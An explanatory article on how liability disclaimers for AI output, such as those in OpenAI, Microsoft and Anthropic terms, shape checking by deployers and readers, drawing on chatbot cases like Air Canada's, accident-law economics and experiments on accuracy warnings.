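# How disclaimers of responsibility affect the checking of AI output

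## What is an accountability disclaimer, and what does checking AI output involve?

An accountability disclaimer is a statement by which someone who supplies or passes on the output of an artificial intelligence (AI) system tries to avoid responsibility for errors in it. Companies put these disclaimers in contracts, in website terms and beneath chat windows, usually with advice to check the output before relying on it. This raises the question of whether an organisation that can disclaim responsibility for AI output will put less effort into checking it before passing it on.

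The best-known example of this kind of error involves Air Canada. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. According to PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026), the chatbot told him he could buy a full-fare ticket and claim the discount afterwards, within 90 days. Air Canada had no such policy and rejected his claim. The airline argued before the British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The tribunal rejected that argument in February 2024.

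If small print under the chat box had read "This assistant can make mistakes," the chatbot's answer would have been just as wrong. But the airline could have argued that it had warned Moffatt not to take the answer on trust, which is a better argument than the one it lost with. If that argument succeeded, Moffatt would bear the cost of the error. An airline that knew in advance that the argument would succeed would also have less reason to find out what its chatbot was telling customers about fares.

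Four parties can have a stake in such an error. The developer is the company that builds the AI model or system ("provider" in the European Union's AI Act). The deployer is the person or organisation that uses the system in its own work and passes its output or actions on to others, here Air Canada. The reader is whoever receives the output and may act on it, here Moffatt, or in other settings a patient, a client or a judge. A third party is someone harmed by the output who never agreed to any terms. LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, ruled on false statements about companies in Google's AI-generated search summaries. Those companies were third parties, and nothing that a person accepts by running a search could bind them.

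An individual can also be a deployer. If a consultant pastes text from ChatGPT into a client's report, the consultant is the deployer and the client is the reader.

### Warnings, labels and exclusions

People discussing AI errors often confuse three kinds of statement. An accuracy warning is a notice that AI output may be wrong, such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes". It does not necessarily change who is liable. An AI label is a notice that AI made or altered the content, and it gives no information about accuracy or liability. A liability exclusion is a contract term stating that a party will not pay for losses caused by errors. The exclusion is the clearest form of accountability disclaimer, but an accuracy warning can also serve as one if the organisation later cites it as a reason not to pay.

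In 2026, BMW Toronto's chatbot, "Quinn", offered a customer $27,162.79 for his 2021 X3, exactly the amount he still owed on the car. The dealership withdrew the offer and explained that the chatbot had confused the loan payout with the purchase price, according to Canadian Auto Dealer's *It's okay to stub your toe* (2026). Carscoops reports that the customer didn't know he was negotiating with AI. With a label, he would have known that, but not that the price was wrong or whether the dealership had to honour it.

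Developers usually issue the warning and the exclusion together. In the terms for its Copilot chatbot, Microsoft (2025) warned users that it "can make mistakes" and, two sentences later, told them to use it "at your own risk". Under the terms, anyone who publishes or shares a response is "solely responsible" for that choice. The same passage described Copilot as "for entertainment purposes only". Microsoft has since agreed that this wording needs updating, according to ITPro's *Microsoft plans tweaks to Copilot terms claiming chatbot is for entertainment purposes only*.

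OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) require ChatGPT users to accept that output "may not always be accurate" and that they rely on it at their "sole risk". Users also agree to evaluate output before using or sharing it, with human review where appropriate. The terms limit OpenAI's total liability to $100 or the fees the user paid over the previous 12 months, whichever is greater. If the clause holds, a user with a free account who loses $5,000 by acting on a wrong answer could recover at most $100.

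Residents of the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK get the same accuracy warning as users elsewhere, but a much narrower exclusion of liability. In its *Europe Terms of Use*, OpenAI promises consumers reasonable skill and care, and accepts responsibility for loss that it causes by breaching the terms or that was reasonably foreseeable when the contract began. The liability cap still applies to business use. Consumers in Lyon and Chicago therefore get the same advice about checking ChatGPT's answers, but their legal positions are quite different if an answer costs them money. Because the warning and the exclusion can vary independently, any study of the effects of "disclaimers" has to specify which it covers.

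Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, explains more fully than its rivals why errors are hard to see. Under its *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), users acknowledge that outputs may contain material inaccuracies even when their detail makes them look accurate, and that they should not rely on any output "without independently confirming" it. The company caps its liability at $100 or six months' fees, and users must cover its losses from claims arising out of their use. These terms also apply to actions Claude takes on a user's behalf.

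Business contracts contain similar disclaimers. Barry reports in *AI Terms of Service Hope You Don't Read the Fine Print* that every major provider of AI to businesses disclaims the accuracy of its output, excludes liability for consequential losses and typically caps damages at 12 months' fees. According to the English law firm EM Law (2026), the usual clauses include one that makes the customer solely responsible for reviewing output and one in which the customer promises not to tell third parties that the supplier has verified it.

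The duty to check can then extend to the customer's own users. Anthropic's terms for schools require the customer to evaluate whether outputs suit its purpose and to notify its users that they should check factual claims independently. Deployers also write their own terms of this kind. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, quotes a clause in which the grocery-delivery company Instacart warns that AI tools "may introduce errors and act inconsistently with your intent" and adds that it "is not responsible". An answer may therefore reach its last reader after two companies have told someone else to check it, and quite possibly without anyone having done so.

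### Suspecting an error, looking for it, finding it

Verification, or checking, means comparing AI output with another source before relying on it. The terms above treat this as a single act. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews experiments on how people use AI advice and divides checking into three steps. The person has to suspect that something may be wrong, look into it, and find the error. An error gets through if any step fails, so a reader who suspects half of the errors she meets, looks into half of those and finds half of the ones she looks into will catch one in eight.

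According to Blanchard and colleagues, readers can become suspicious of an answer in two ways. They may notice that it is implausible, contradicts itself or conflicts with what they already know. Or they may know that certain kinds of content, such as numbers, policy provisions, medical guidance and citations, are wrong more often or matter more. False answers are often as fluent and confident as true ones, so there may be nothing in the text to notice. Readers are also usually busy with something else, such as booking a flight or choosing a medicine, and in ordinary cooperative conversation people seldom judge whether each sentence is true unless something prompts them.

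The setting makes customers even less wary. PYMNTS points out that an invented policy carries the same authority as a real one when it comes through a company's own support channel. *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, an article on the law of chatbots, similarly suggests that customers have little reason to think of fact-checking a chatbot with a branded interface and an official customer-service role.

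Moffatt could have checked the chatbot's answer, since the correct information was elsewhere on Air Canada's website. But checking would have taken time that the chatbot was there to save, and he had no particular reason to do it. Even with the right page open, he might not have been able to identify the error, because he would have had two contradictory statements from the same airline and no obvious way to tell which one it would stand by.

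Relying on an answer is different from suspecting or checking it. Some people suspect an answer and use it anyway, while others reject it without having identified any error. Blanchard and colleagues found that nearly every study measured reliance, while few measured suspicion or checking directly. If people in an experiment followed bad advice less often, they did not necessarily check more.

Deployers go through the same steps, with some advantages. An airline holds its own fare rules, so it already has the second source. It can also act before any reader sees the output, by having staff review answers or by tying the system to verified documents. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) recommends that companies test, monitor and audit chatbots that deal with consumers. An employee at BMW Toronto spotted the wrong price, but only after the offer had gone out and the customer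 had an appointment to complete the sale.

The reader is sometimes better placed than the deployer to check AI output. The BMW customer knew, or could easily look up, what he owed on his car, and might have wondered why the dealership's valuation matched it to the cent. Readers may also have the best information about their own symptoms or plans. But when the output concerns a company's own policies, a disclaimer shifts the checking from the company, which wrote them, to the reader, who has to find them.

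### What makes checking costly

Checking mainly takes time, and how much depends on how easy it is to find a second source. A citation makes this easier. An explanation may make people less likely to look for one. Blanchard and colleagues describe evidence that explanations increase reliance on correct and incorrect answers alike, perhaps because they make an answer feel complete without making it easier to test. Some checks also need expertise. OpenAI's *Service Terms* instruct professional users of ChatGPT for Healthcare always to verify its information and to exercise independent judgment about the patient, which only someone with medical training can do.

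Errors are also rare. In a 2026 test, the company Searchable put more than 72,000 questions about British high-street retailers to ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and the AI search engine Perplexity, and graded the answers against verified information. One answer in 16 was false, according to Retail Focus' *Nearly two thirds of UK high street retailers suffer from AI chatbot inaccuracies*. Engage Web's *Research finds AI chatbots providing incorrect info on UK retailers* gives error rates of 10% for Perplexity, 5% for Gemini and 4% for ChatGPT. These figures are useful as an order of magnitude, but Searchable has an interest in the result because it sells services to businesses that worry about how they appear in AI answers, and an error rate for shop addresses does not carry over to medical or legal questions.

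Suppose that each check takes two minutes and never misses an error. If one answer in 16 is wrong, a reader who checks everything spends 32 minutes for each error she finds. At ChatGPT's 4% error rate, she spends 50 minutes, because she confirms 24 correct answers for every wrong one. A more accurate system makes fewer errors, but each one takes longer to find, so a reader who stops checking may be acting sensibly when the stakes are low. A shop's address is hardly worth two minutes of checking, while a drug dose is worth much more, but both appear in the same confident prose.

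### Who pays, under three arrangements

Whether checking is worthwhile also depends on who pays for the harm from uncaught errors. Under a negligence rule, a deployer pays for a loss only if the loss resulted from its taking less care than a reasonable person would have taken in its position. Under strict liability, it pays for the harm its errors cause, however careful it was. Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care because someone else bears part of the loss, as when the owner of an insured bicycle stops locking it.

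With these ideas in hand, it is possible to compare three ways of treating the deployer.

1. **Release.** The deployer gives a disclaimer and the law lets it rely on it. Moffatt bears the cost of the invented policy, and the airline's remaining reasons to check are its reputation and the wish to keep its customers.
2. **Warning without release.** The deployer may warn readers as much as it likes but remains liable. The warning may help Moffatt protect himself, yet the airline still pays if he relies on the answer and the ordinary conditions of liability are met. DLA Piper sees courts leaning this way for chatbots on companies' own websites, though the law varies with the setting and the kind of claim.
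3. **Review or label.** The deployer must put an AI label on the output unless a human has reviewed it and, in the full form of the rule, someone takes responsibility for it. The airline's live chatbot would carry the label, while a fare guide that an employee had checked and the airline stood behind could appear without one.

A review-or-label rule lets the deployer choose between reviewing AI output and labelling it as unreviewed. Other law still determines who is liable for an error in labelled output. The rule also tempts deployers to drop the label after a sham review, in which someone signs off on the output without examining its substance.

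A deployer's responsibility share is the fraction of the expected loss from an error that it bears itself, after allowing for the chance that nobody holds it to account. If an airline must fully compensate every misled customer who brings a claim, but only one in ten does, its share is about a tenth. Publicity can raise this share even when no court is involved. BMW Toronto, for example, reinstated Quinn's offer after CBC News contacted it, at a reported cost of about $7,000.

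## What does economic theory predict when a deployer can pass on the cost of errors?

In the economic theory of accidents, people take a precaution when it saves them more than it costs them. A deployer therefore checks AI output when its responsibility share, multiplied by the loss that checking would avoid, exceeds the cost of the check. A disclaimer lowers that share without changing the avoidable loss or the cost of the check, so the deployer has less reason to check.

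### When checking pays for the deployer

Suppose an AI answer has a 10% chance of being wrong and an error costs the reader $10,000. The expected loss, meaning the average over many such answers, is $1,000. For $300, the deployer can have an employee check the answer, which cuts the chance of an uncaught error to 2% and the expected loss to $200. Including the $300 for the check, the total expected cost falls from $1,000 to $500.

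If checking an answer costs $300 and cuts the expected loss from errors from $1,000 to $200, a deployer that bears the whole loss will check. So will one that bears half of it, because it spends $300 to save itself $400. Below a share of 37.5%, checking costs the deployer more than it saves. A full disclaimer that courts uphold reduces the deployer's share to zero, provided errors don't damage its reputation. The deployer then stops checking, and the combined cost of checking and errors rises from $500 to $1,000 per answer. The deployer is $500 better off than if it bore the whole loss, while a reader whom it would otherwise have compensated in full is $1,000 worse off.

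Shavell (2002), in *Economic Analysis of Accident Law*, derives the same result for accidents in general. If only the injurer can prevent an accident, and he is not liable, he takes no care because he would bear its cost without benefiting from it. Under strict liability he pays for both the precautions and the harm, so the level of care that minimizes his costs also minimizes total costs.

Because there is a threshold, a disclaimer does not always affect whether a deployer checks. A deployer that would lose $4,000 in business from a wrong answer bears the equivalent of a 40% share of the cost, so it will keep checking even with a disclaimer. An airline that bears only a tenth of the cost, because few misled customers file claims, has no financial reason to check even without a disclaimer, and banning disclaimers would not by itself give it one.

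In practice, checks also vary in thoroughness, and a deployer drops the most thorough ones first as its share of the loss falls. Suppose a second reviewer would cost $100 and cut the chance of an error from 2% to 0.5%. That would reduce the expected loss by another $150, so the deployer would gain from adding the reviewer only if it bore more than two-thirds of the loss. If a partial disclaimer lowered its share from 100% to 50%, it would drop the second reviewer but keep the first.

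The 37.5% threshold assumes strict liability. Under a negligence rule, the threshold falls to 30% if courts treat the $300 check as reasonable care, because a deployer that checks then avoids its share of the whole $1,000.

Negligence rules fall short because courts can only demand the kinds of care they can observe. In Shavell's example, a court can establish how fast a driver was going but not how often he checked the rear-view mirror. Similarly, a court can find out whether an employee signed off on an AI answer but will struggle to find out how attentively she read it. Strict liability gives the deployer a reason to care about both.

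Liability also affects how much AI output a deployer produces. Suppose that using AI for an answer saves an airline $400 in staff time, but checking and errors together cost at least $500. It would be better not to use AI for that answer, and an airline under strict liability would not. Under negligence, the airline pays only for the $300 check, so it would use AI. With a full disclaimer, it would use AI whenever doing so saved any staff time, and would not check the answers.

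### When the reader can check too

So far the reader has done nothing, but disclaimers are usually defended on the grounds that she can protect herself from errors. Whether she can depends on what it costs her. Suppose the answer concerns an airline's fare rules, and she would have to spend $900 worth of time to halve the risk of error. Checking would save her $500 on average, so she sensibly doesn't do it. With a full disclaimer, nobody checks, and the expected cost stays at $1,000.

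Now suppose the answer concerns something she knows well, as the BMW customer knew his own loan balance. Her check costs $100 and works as well as the deployer's. The total cost is then $300 if she checks and $500 if the deployer does, so moving the task to her is efficient.

However, this works only if enough readers check. The cost is $300 for each reader who checks and $1,000 for each who doesn't, so the average falls below the $500 cost of leaving the job with the deployer only if more than five readers in seven, or about 71%, check. If half of them do, the average is $650. Experiments are needed to find out how many readers do check.

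In this example, a reader who bore the loss and knew the odds would check, since she would spend $100 to save $800. But if she believed that fewer than one answer in 80 was wrong, she would skip the check as a waste of money, even though the true figure is one in ten.

These figures are also for answers with a single reader. A fare guide may have thousands, and one check by the deployer protects all of them, so they don't each have to check for themselves. With the same figures, a check by the deployer costs less overall than checks by the readers once there are more than three of them. This doesn't apply to private chatbot conversations, where each customer gets her own answer.

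It is often best for both sides to take some precaution. Suppose the reader can make a quick $20 check that catches half the errors that reach her. If the deployer also makes its $300 check, the expected loss falls to $100 and the total cost to $420, the lowest of any option. Whether both sides make their checks depends on the rule.

| Rule | Does the deployer check? | Does the reader check? | Total expected cost |
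|---|---|---|---|
| Full disclaimer | No | Yes | $520 |
| Deployer compensates every loss in full | Yes | No | $500 |
| Deployer bears 78% of the loss | Yes | Yes | $420 |
| Deployer is liable only if it did not check | Yes | Yes | $420 |

In this example, a disclaimer makes the reader more careful and full compensation makes her less careful. Shavell finds the same pattern in an example where the total cost is 11 if both sides take care, 13 if the injurer always pays and 14 if the injurer never pays. Both sides take care under a negligence rule, the injurer to avoid liability and the victim to reduce any remaining loss, which she then bears. Strict liability can achieve the same result if careless victims lose their claim.

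Another solution is to split the loss, as product warranties do. A washing machine may break down because the manufacturer built it badly or because the owner overloaded it. With a full warranty the owner has less reason to be careful, and with no warranty the manufacturer has less reason to build it well. Economists call this double moral hazard, and Cooper and Ross (1985), in *Product Warranties and Double Moral Hazard*, use it to explain why warranties cover only part of the loss. The problem arises when buyers cannot readily see the quality of the product and sellers cannot see how carefully buyers use it (Cooper and Ross, 1988, *An Intertemporal Model of Warranties*).

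AI output fits this description fairly well. The reader cannot tell whether anyone checked the answer, and the deployer cannot tell whether the reader will check it. The analogy supports some limits on what deployers pay, but not a full exclusion, which removes the seller's incentive entirely. The right split can also be hard to find. In the example above, both sides check only if the deployer's share is between 75% and 80%. A court or regulator would need to know a great deal about the costs of checking to set a share in that range. Under the negligence rule, it would only need to know whether the deployer's check was worth making.

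### When disclaimers should do no harm

There is a respectable argument that disclaimers make no difference to checking. Shavell makes it for firms that sell to perfectly informed customers in a competitive market. Suppose a product costs $10 to make and, without precautions, causes its buyer an expected loss of $9. The firm can reduce that loss to $3 by spending another $2. Even if firms are never liable, a careless firm's product costs the buyer $19 in total, including the expected loss, while a careful firm's costs $15. Informed buyers choose the careful firm despite its higher price, and the careless firm goes out of business.

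By this argument, an AI deployer with a disclaimer that fully protected it from liability would still check its output, because customers would pay for checking that adds $300 to the cost of supplying an answer but saves them $800. An unchecked service might also sell to people who do not need accuracy, such as someone looking for gift ideas. Forcing that service to accept liability would make these customers pay for protection they do not want.

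The argument requires customers to know how often each firm's answers are wrong. If they know only the industry average, a firm that checks more carefully than its rivals cannot charge extra for doing so. Customers must also be able to choose another firm. Someone flying to a family funeral is unlikely to have compared the error rates of airlines' chatbots, and may have only one airline available.

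Reputation can also give a deployer some reason to check its output, even when customers don't know in advance how often it makes errors. A deployer that misleads customers may lose their business later, but only if they discover the error and connect it with the deployer. A customer who doesn't apply for a refund because of a wrong answer may never learn that the answer was wrong.

### When disclaimers should do harm

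The market outcome reverses when customers misjudge the risk. Suppose they believe only 1% of unchecked answers are wrong, when 10% are. They value the deployer's check at $80, because they think it reduces an expected loss of $100 to $20. The firm that checks has to charge $300 more, so it loses customers to the firm that doesn't. The economist Michael Spence showed in 1977 that misperceptions of this kind generally cause a market failure, which can be difficult to correct.

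Making the deployer liable avoids the problem because customers no longer need to know the risk. The deployer knows it, or can find out, and includes the expected loss in its price. An accuracy warning might also help if it corrected customers' beliefs about the risk, but a published error rate would be more useful. The warning "can make mistakes" is true both of a system that is wrong once in 1,000 answers and of one that is wrong once in ten, so it gives a customer who already believes the risk is 1% no reason to change her decision.

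Spence's model also assumes that consumers' beliefs about a product's reliability depend only on its actual reliability, but sellers can influence those beliefs in other ways. For example, a deployer could increase its customers' trust with a branded interface while using its terms to disclaim responsibility for the consequences.

There is one argument for releasing sellers from liability even when buyers underestimate their losses. Polinsky and Rogerson (1983), in *Products Liability, Consumer Misperceptions, and Market Power*, find that strict liability is best in a competitive market, that negligence is better if sellers have enough market power, and that no liability may be best if they have even more. A seller with market power charges too much and sells too little, while buyers who underestimate a risk buy too much, so the two effects can partly cancel out. Because this argument depends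 on how much people buy, it has little force for a chatbot that an airline provides free to people who already have tickets.

Third parties are outside the market, so they have no influence over price or quality. The companies that Google's AI search summaries described falsely were not choosing a search engine, and they could not have paid Google a little more for better checking. The people running the searches could have, but they were not the ones harmed. So even perfectly informed customers are no substitute for liability when errors harm third parties. If a deployer can avoid that liability, either because it has legal immunity or because third parties never learn who harmed them, the simple model applies in full.

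Deployers that could not pay for their errors can also check too little, even if they never use a disclaimer. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of an injurer with assets of $30,000 who faces a liability of $100,000. He treats it as a liability of $30,000, because that is all he can lose, and so takes too little care. In the checking example, a start-up with $3,500 would in effect bear 35% of a $10,000 error. It would not check under strict liability, where the threshold is 37.5%, but it would under negligence, where the threshold is 30%. This agrees with Shavell's general finding that the problem is milder under negligence, because taking care removes the liability altogether.

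A contractual cap on damages has the same effect for a company of any size. With a $100 cap, like the one for free ChatGPT accounts, a developer pays at most 1% of a $10,000 loss.

Insurance is only a partial remedy. The injurer with $30,000 has little reason to buy coverage for $100,000, since seven-tenths of the premium would go toward losses he could not have paid for himself. If he does buy it, the insurer can charge him less for taking more care only if it can observe how careful he is. Otherwise, the coverage makes him less careful. An insurer might easily verify that an AI deployer has a review system, but find it much harder to verify that the reviewers read the output.

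### Dividing the loss between developer and deployer

*Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2025) applies this kind of reasoning to AI. Unlike the simple model, it also lets the developer reduce errors by building a better system. The model has two players, a developer and an "operator", who uses the system to make decisions and is therefore a deployer. In a later version (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026), the operator is an expert, such as a doctor deciding whether to perform surgery or a lawyer deciding whether to go to trial. The model runs in four steps.

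1. The developer decides how much to spend on improving accuracy and sets a price. Everyone knows the baseline accuracy of the technology, but only the developer knows what it has added.
2. The deployer decides whether to buy the system. If it does, the system recommends either a safe option or a risky one.
3. The deployer can pay to check the recommendation. A check may reveal that the system hallucinated, meaning that it relied on false information, but some hallucinations escape it.
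4. The deployer chooses an option. The risky one brings it a benefit, but in bad circumstances also harms someone else and damages the deployer's reputation.

Accuracy in this model is the probability that the system has not hallucinated. A hallucinated recommendation is still right half the time, by chance. A deployer that finds a hallucination does not learn the right answer and has to rely on what it knew before. Most of the analysis concerns options that would be too dangerous to choose without further information.

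If the deployer is liable, it checks as much as it should, because it receives the benefit, pays for the check and answers for the harm, and so takes all three into account. When the AI's accuracy is low, the deployer ignores it and chooses the safe option. In a middle range it checks, and when accuracy is high it follows the recommendation without checking. In one numerical example, the risky option is worth 4 to the deployer but has a 30% chance of causing a harm of 20, and a check costs 0.2 and catches 80% of hallucinations. Putting these values into the formulas gives a middle range of about 14% to 89% accuracy.

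If the developer is liable instead, the deployer in this example never checks. It follows every recommendation to take the risk, because it keeps the benefit and someone else pays for the harm. Only concern for its reputation restrains it, and with these values that concern is not enough to make it check.

When reputation matters more, the results are less predictable. The deployer may check too much, by using and checking a system that is too inaccurate to be worth using. Or it may be too cautious and avoid the AI altogether, because it knows it would not check the output and fears the embarrassment of an error.

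If only the deployer is liable, the developer spends nothing on improving accuracy. Deployers cannot see what the developer has spent, so they pay for the accuracy they expect rather than the accuracy they get. A liable developer does invest, because greater accuracy reduces the damages it expects to pay, but it invests less than would be ideal.

Which liability rule is better depends on how accurate the technology already is. While systems are mediocre, the deployer's checks may be worth more than the developer's improvements. Once systems are accurate enough, checking is not worthwhile under either rule, and the rules differ only in that a liable developer keeps improving its product. In the numerical example, developer liability becomes the better rule at a baseline accuracy of about 65%, but a liable deployer would keep checking until accuracy reached 89%. Between those two levels, developer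 liability is the better rule even though it leads the deployer to skip useful checks.

The result depends heavily on deployers being unable to observe how accurate a system is. If they could, they would pay more for a more accurate one, and holding deployers liable would lead to both the right investment in accuracy and the right amount of checking. Reliable public measurements of accuracy could therefore be quite valuable, at least where they cover the task the deployer uses the system for.

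### A rule that rewards the deployer for checking

De Chiara and colleagues also consider a conditional rule, under which the developer is liable if the deployer checked the output and the deployer is liable if it didn't. This looks like an attractive compromise because the deployer has a strong reason to check and the developer still pays for some of the errors that get through.

However, the deployer now checks to escape liability, whether or not the check is useful. If courts can verify that it checked but not what it found, and it has little reputation to lose, it may discover a hallucination and follow the recommendation anyway. With the same example values, it would pay for the check at every level of accuracy up to about 95%, even though the result would never change its decision.

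The rule works better if courts can also verify what the check found, because a deployer that found a hallucination and ignored it would then be liable. But this requires good records and possibly expensive litigation. The rule also has a problem with very accurate systems, because the deployer stops checking them, which leaves the deployer liable and the developer with no reason to invest.

### How better AI can make things worse

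A more accurate system can raise the total expected cost of errors and checking if it leads the deployer to stop checks that are still worthwhile. If the deployer in the example of the $300 check bears half the loss, it checks when the error rate is 10%, and the total expected cost is $500. Suppose a better model lowers the error rate to 7%, and the check still catches four errors in five. Checking would avoid $560 of expected loss, but the deployer's half of that is only $280, less than the price of the check, so it stops checking and the total expected cost rises to $700. A deployer that bore the whole loss would have kept checking, at a total expected cost of $440.

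De Chiara and colleagues find a similar effect when the developer is liable and the deployer has a reputation to protect. A small rise in the AI's baseline accuracy can lead the deployer to stop checking while checks are still worth making. They also find that better checkers can lead to worse AI, because when deployers catch more hallucinations, fewer end in damages and the developer has less reason to prevent them.

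Checking can also decline for a good reason. If the error rate fell to 3%, the $300 check would prevent only $240 of loss, and even a fully liable deployer would be right to drop it. Dropping a check is justified when it costs more than the whole loss it would prevent, including the part the deployer doesn't pay.

### What the model implies for disclaimers

De Chiara and colleagues' model divides the loss between the developer and the deployer, whereas a deployer's disclaimer moves it to readers. The people harmed in the model are bystanders, who cannot check anything or take their business elsewhere. The model therefore cannot show whether readers would make up for the checking that a deployer stopped doing.

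Developers and deployers often both disclaim responsibility, but the two disclaimers have different effects. When a developer disclaims responsibility to a deployer that remains liable to its own customers, the result is deployer liability, which gives the deployer the right incentive to check but weakens the developer's incentive to improve accuracy. When the deployer also disclaims responsibility, neither company is liable for the harm. De Chiara and colleagues conclude that this would combine "the worst outcomes of the two regimes": only reputation would limit the deployer's risk-taking, and the developer would not invest in accuracy.

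The exception is a deployer that suffers the harm itself, such as a firm that uses AI to write software for internal use and loses its own data as a result. It would check just as carefully without liability. A developer's disclaimer to such a firm is much less troubling than a hospital's disclaimer to its patients.

### When the employee who checks does not bear the loss

So far this section has treated the deployer as a single person. In practice, a company may bear the whole loss from an error while the employee who could prevent it bears very little. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models this situation. A worker can do a task by hand, give it to AI and check the result, or give it to AI without checking. She weighs her own rewards, effort and losses from failure, and her employer has different stakes.

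In the main example, the worker succeeds 75% of the time and the AI 65% of the time. The difference between success and failure is worth 14 to the worker and 26 to the employer. Consider a worker who is poor at spotting AI errors and for whom the task takes effort worth 2. If she gives the task to the AI and doesn't check the output, she saves that effort and loses 1.4 from the extra failures, so she delegates even though she judges the AI's abilities correctly. Her employer loses 2.6 from the same failures and values her saved effort at only 30%, or 0.6, which leaves it with a net loss of 2.

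In the basic version of the model, a worker does best by delegating either all of her work or none of it. Two people with nearly the same ability to detect errors may therefore work in entirely different ways, and a slightly better AI system can move someone from careful manual work to unchecked delegation. Huang and colleagues find that more capable AI can reduce the quality of work by people who are weak at checking, while those who are good at it benefit. If they add a rising cost of heavy delegation to the model, the switch becomes more gradual, but quality can still fall.

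Huang and colleagues show how to fit the model to data, using the records of one clinician reading chest X-rays. Working alone, the clinician matched the experts on all 14 conditions in 44.7% of 38 cases. The AI alone did so in 36.8%, and the clinician with AI in 39.5%, in about a third less time. Under the model's assumptions, these figures imply that the clinician detected only about 9% of the AI's errors. One clinician and 38 cases cannot establish a general pattern, and the paper presents this as an illustration rather than a test. But it shows how a person can save time with AI while someone else, in this case the patient, bears the consequences of lower accuracy.

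Removing a company's disclaimer may therefore not be enough to change what its employees do. Suppose the company bears all of a $10,000 loss, but an employee's bonus and job prospects expose her to only 20% of it. If checking lowers the chance of the loss by 8 percentage points, it saves her $160 on average. Checking takes effort she values at $300, so she skips it unless the company rewards her with more than $140 or makes checking part of her job in some other way. Liability gives the company a reason to offer that reward, which it would not have under a full disclaimer.

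Huang and colleagues find that rewards for checking make workers more likely to check and reduce the range of cases in which AI lowers quality. However, the reward in their model depends on the worker's checking effort, so the employer has to be able to observe that effort. If the employer can see only that the worker signed off on the answer, it could end up paying the same reward for a sham review.

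## Do readers check more when a warning says the AI may be wrong?

If a deployer stops checking because a disclaimer protects it, readers can still catch the errors by checking the output themselves. Developers and deployers usually ask them to do this in a short notice, such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." In experiments, notices like this have had little or no effect on how much people rely on AI output. It is less clear whether they lead people to check it, because researchers have seldom recorded checking.

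In their 2026 review, Blanchard and colleagues list 18 studies in which people used AI for tasks such as choosing a car, answering medical questions or planning a trip. They conclude that general warnings are among the easiest measures for an organisation to adopt, but have the weakest and most mixed effects. By their classification, all 18 studies examined reliance, six examined checking and two examined suspicion. The three studies that tested a general warning did not examine checking or suspicion.

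### Three experiments on general warnings

Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested ChatGPT's own notice on 186 fourth-year medical students. Each student read three cases and chose between two diagnoses that both fitted the symptoms. Students then saw feedback, attributed to ChatGPT, that argued for the other diagnosis, and they could change their answer. They changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time with the notice and 15.3% of the time without it.

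This is weaker evidence against warnings than the paper's title suggests. The students were already ignoring ChatGPT more than four times in five, and they gave its advice half the weight that people gave advice in earlier experiments of this type. A warning might do more for people who trust AI too much. The estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval that runs from more than halving the odds of a change to more than doubling them. Because both diagnoses fitted each case, taking the advice was not necessarily a mistake.

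Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025), in *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, used text that was meant to mislead. In their first experiment, with 603 American adults, most participants read a one-sided article, produced with ChatGPT 3.5, in favour of trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for companies and the rich benefit everyone. One group saw the ChatGPT notice after the article. Everyone then rated their agreement with seven statements about the theory. The article shifted readers' opinions, and the notice did not measurably change the size of that shift.

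Another group first read a 174-word passage explaining that AI can repeat human biases and make false claims. These readers trusted AI less, but the article influenced them about as much as it did readers who hadn't seen the passage. A second experiment, with 620 people and an article full of invented experts and statistics, gave a similar result. A 77-word note at the end of the article did reduce its influence. The note said that fact-checkers had found some of the article's arguments misleading, and summarised the criticisms of the theory. It reduced the article's influence more than the passage did, but the difference was too small to be statistically reliable. The article had no detectable influence on readers who got both.

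Spearing and colleagues suggest that readers who had learned to distrust AI still did not know enough economics to find the article's error. The note gave them the result of a check that someone else had done. To attach such a note, a deployer has to check the output first, which a disclaimer would let it avoid doing.

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) got a better result for a general warning in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*. They gave 400 people two hard logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and asked them to estimate the contents of jars in two photographs. Participants answered each question, saw advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o, and then answered again, with a small bonus for accuracy. The researchers made sure the advice was often wrong. One group saw a reminder to verify the information, another saw highlights on words the model was uncertain about, and a third received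 advice that implied an answer without stating it.

The table shows how often people switched to the AI's answer on the LSAT questions when they had first chosen a different one.

| Group | Switched when the AI was right | Switched when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 66% | 56% |
| Reminder to verify | 71% | 44% |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% |
| Answer implied but not stated | 58% | 37% |

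Highlighting and implied answers seem to have made people more reluctant to follow any advice, good or bad. The reminder was the only measure that significantly improved the ratio of good switches to bad ones, which is what a warning should do. But this was the only significant result among a dozen comparisons of that ratio, and that many comparisons will quite often produce one by chance. The reminder did not significantly improve the ratio for the jars, and the people who saw it did not give significantly better final answers on either task.

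Bo and colleagues had also asked participants not to consult outside sources, so people who read the reminder to verify could only reconsider what they had been shown. Of the three groups with an added measure, theirs was the closest to the plain-advice group in time spent on the advice, so they probably did not work much harder.

### What people actually look up

Researchers have to watch people to find out whether they check AI output. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six factual questions and a chatbot based on GPT-4.1, whose first answer was wrong half the time. A button on the page opened a Google search, and a browser extension logged the address of every page participants visited. Of the 199 people, 82 consulted a source other than AI on all six questions, and 63 never did.

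Checking depended mostly on personal habit. People who trusted chatbots checked much less, and people checked somewhat more when they thought a question was hard for the chatbot. Whether the chatbot's answer was wrong made no detectable difference to how much people checked.

Even if each of the other 54 participants had checked five questions out of six, the group would have checked only 64% of the answers against a source other than AI. That is below the 71% at which leaving the checking to readers became worthwhile in the earlier example. The setting also encouraged checking in some ways, since participants knew that the extension was logging their visits and had a search button in front of them. However, a correct answer earned them only 10 pence.

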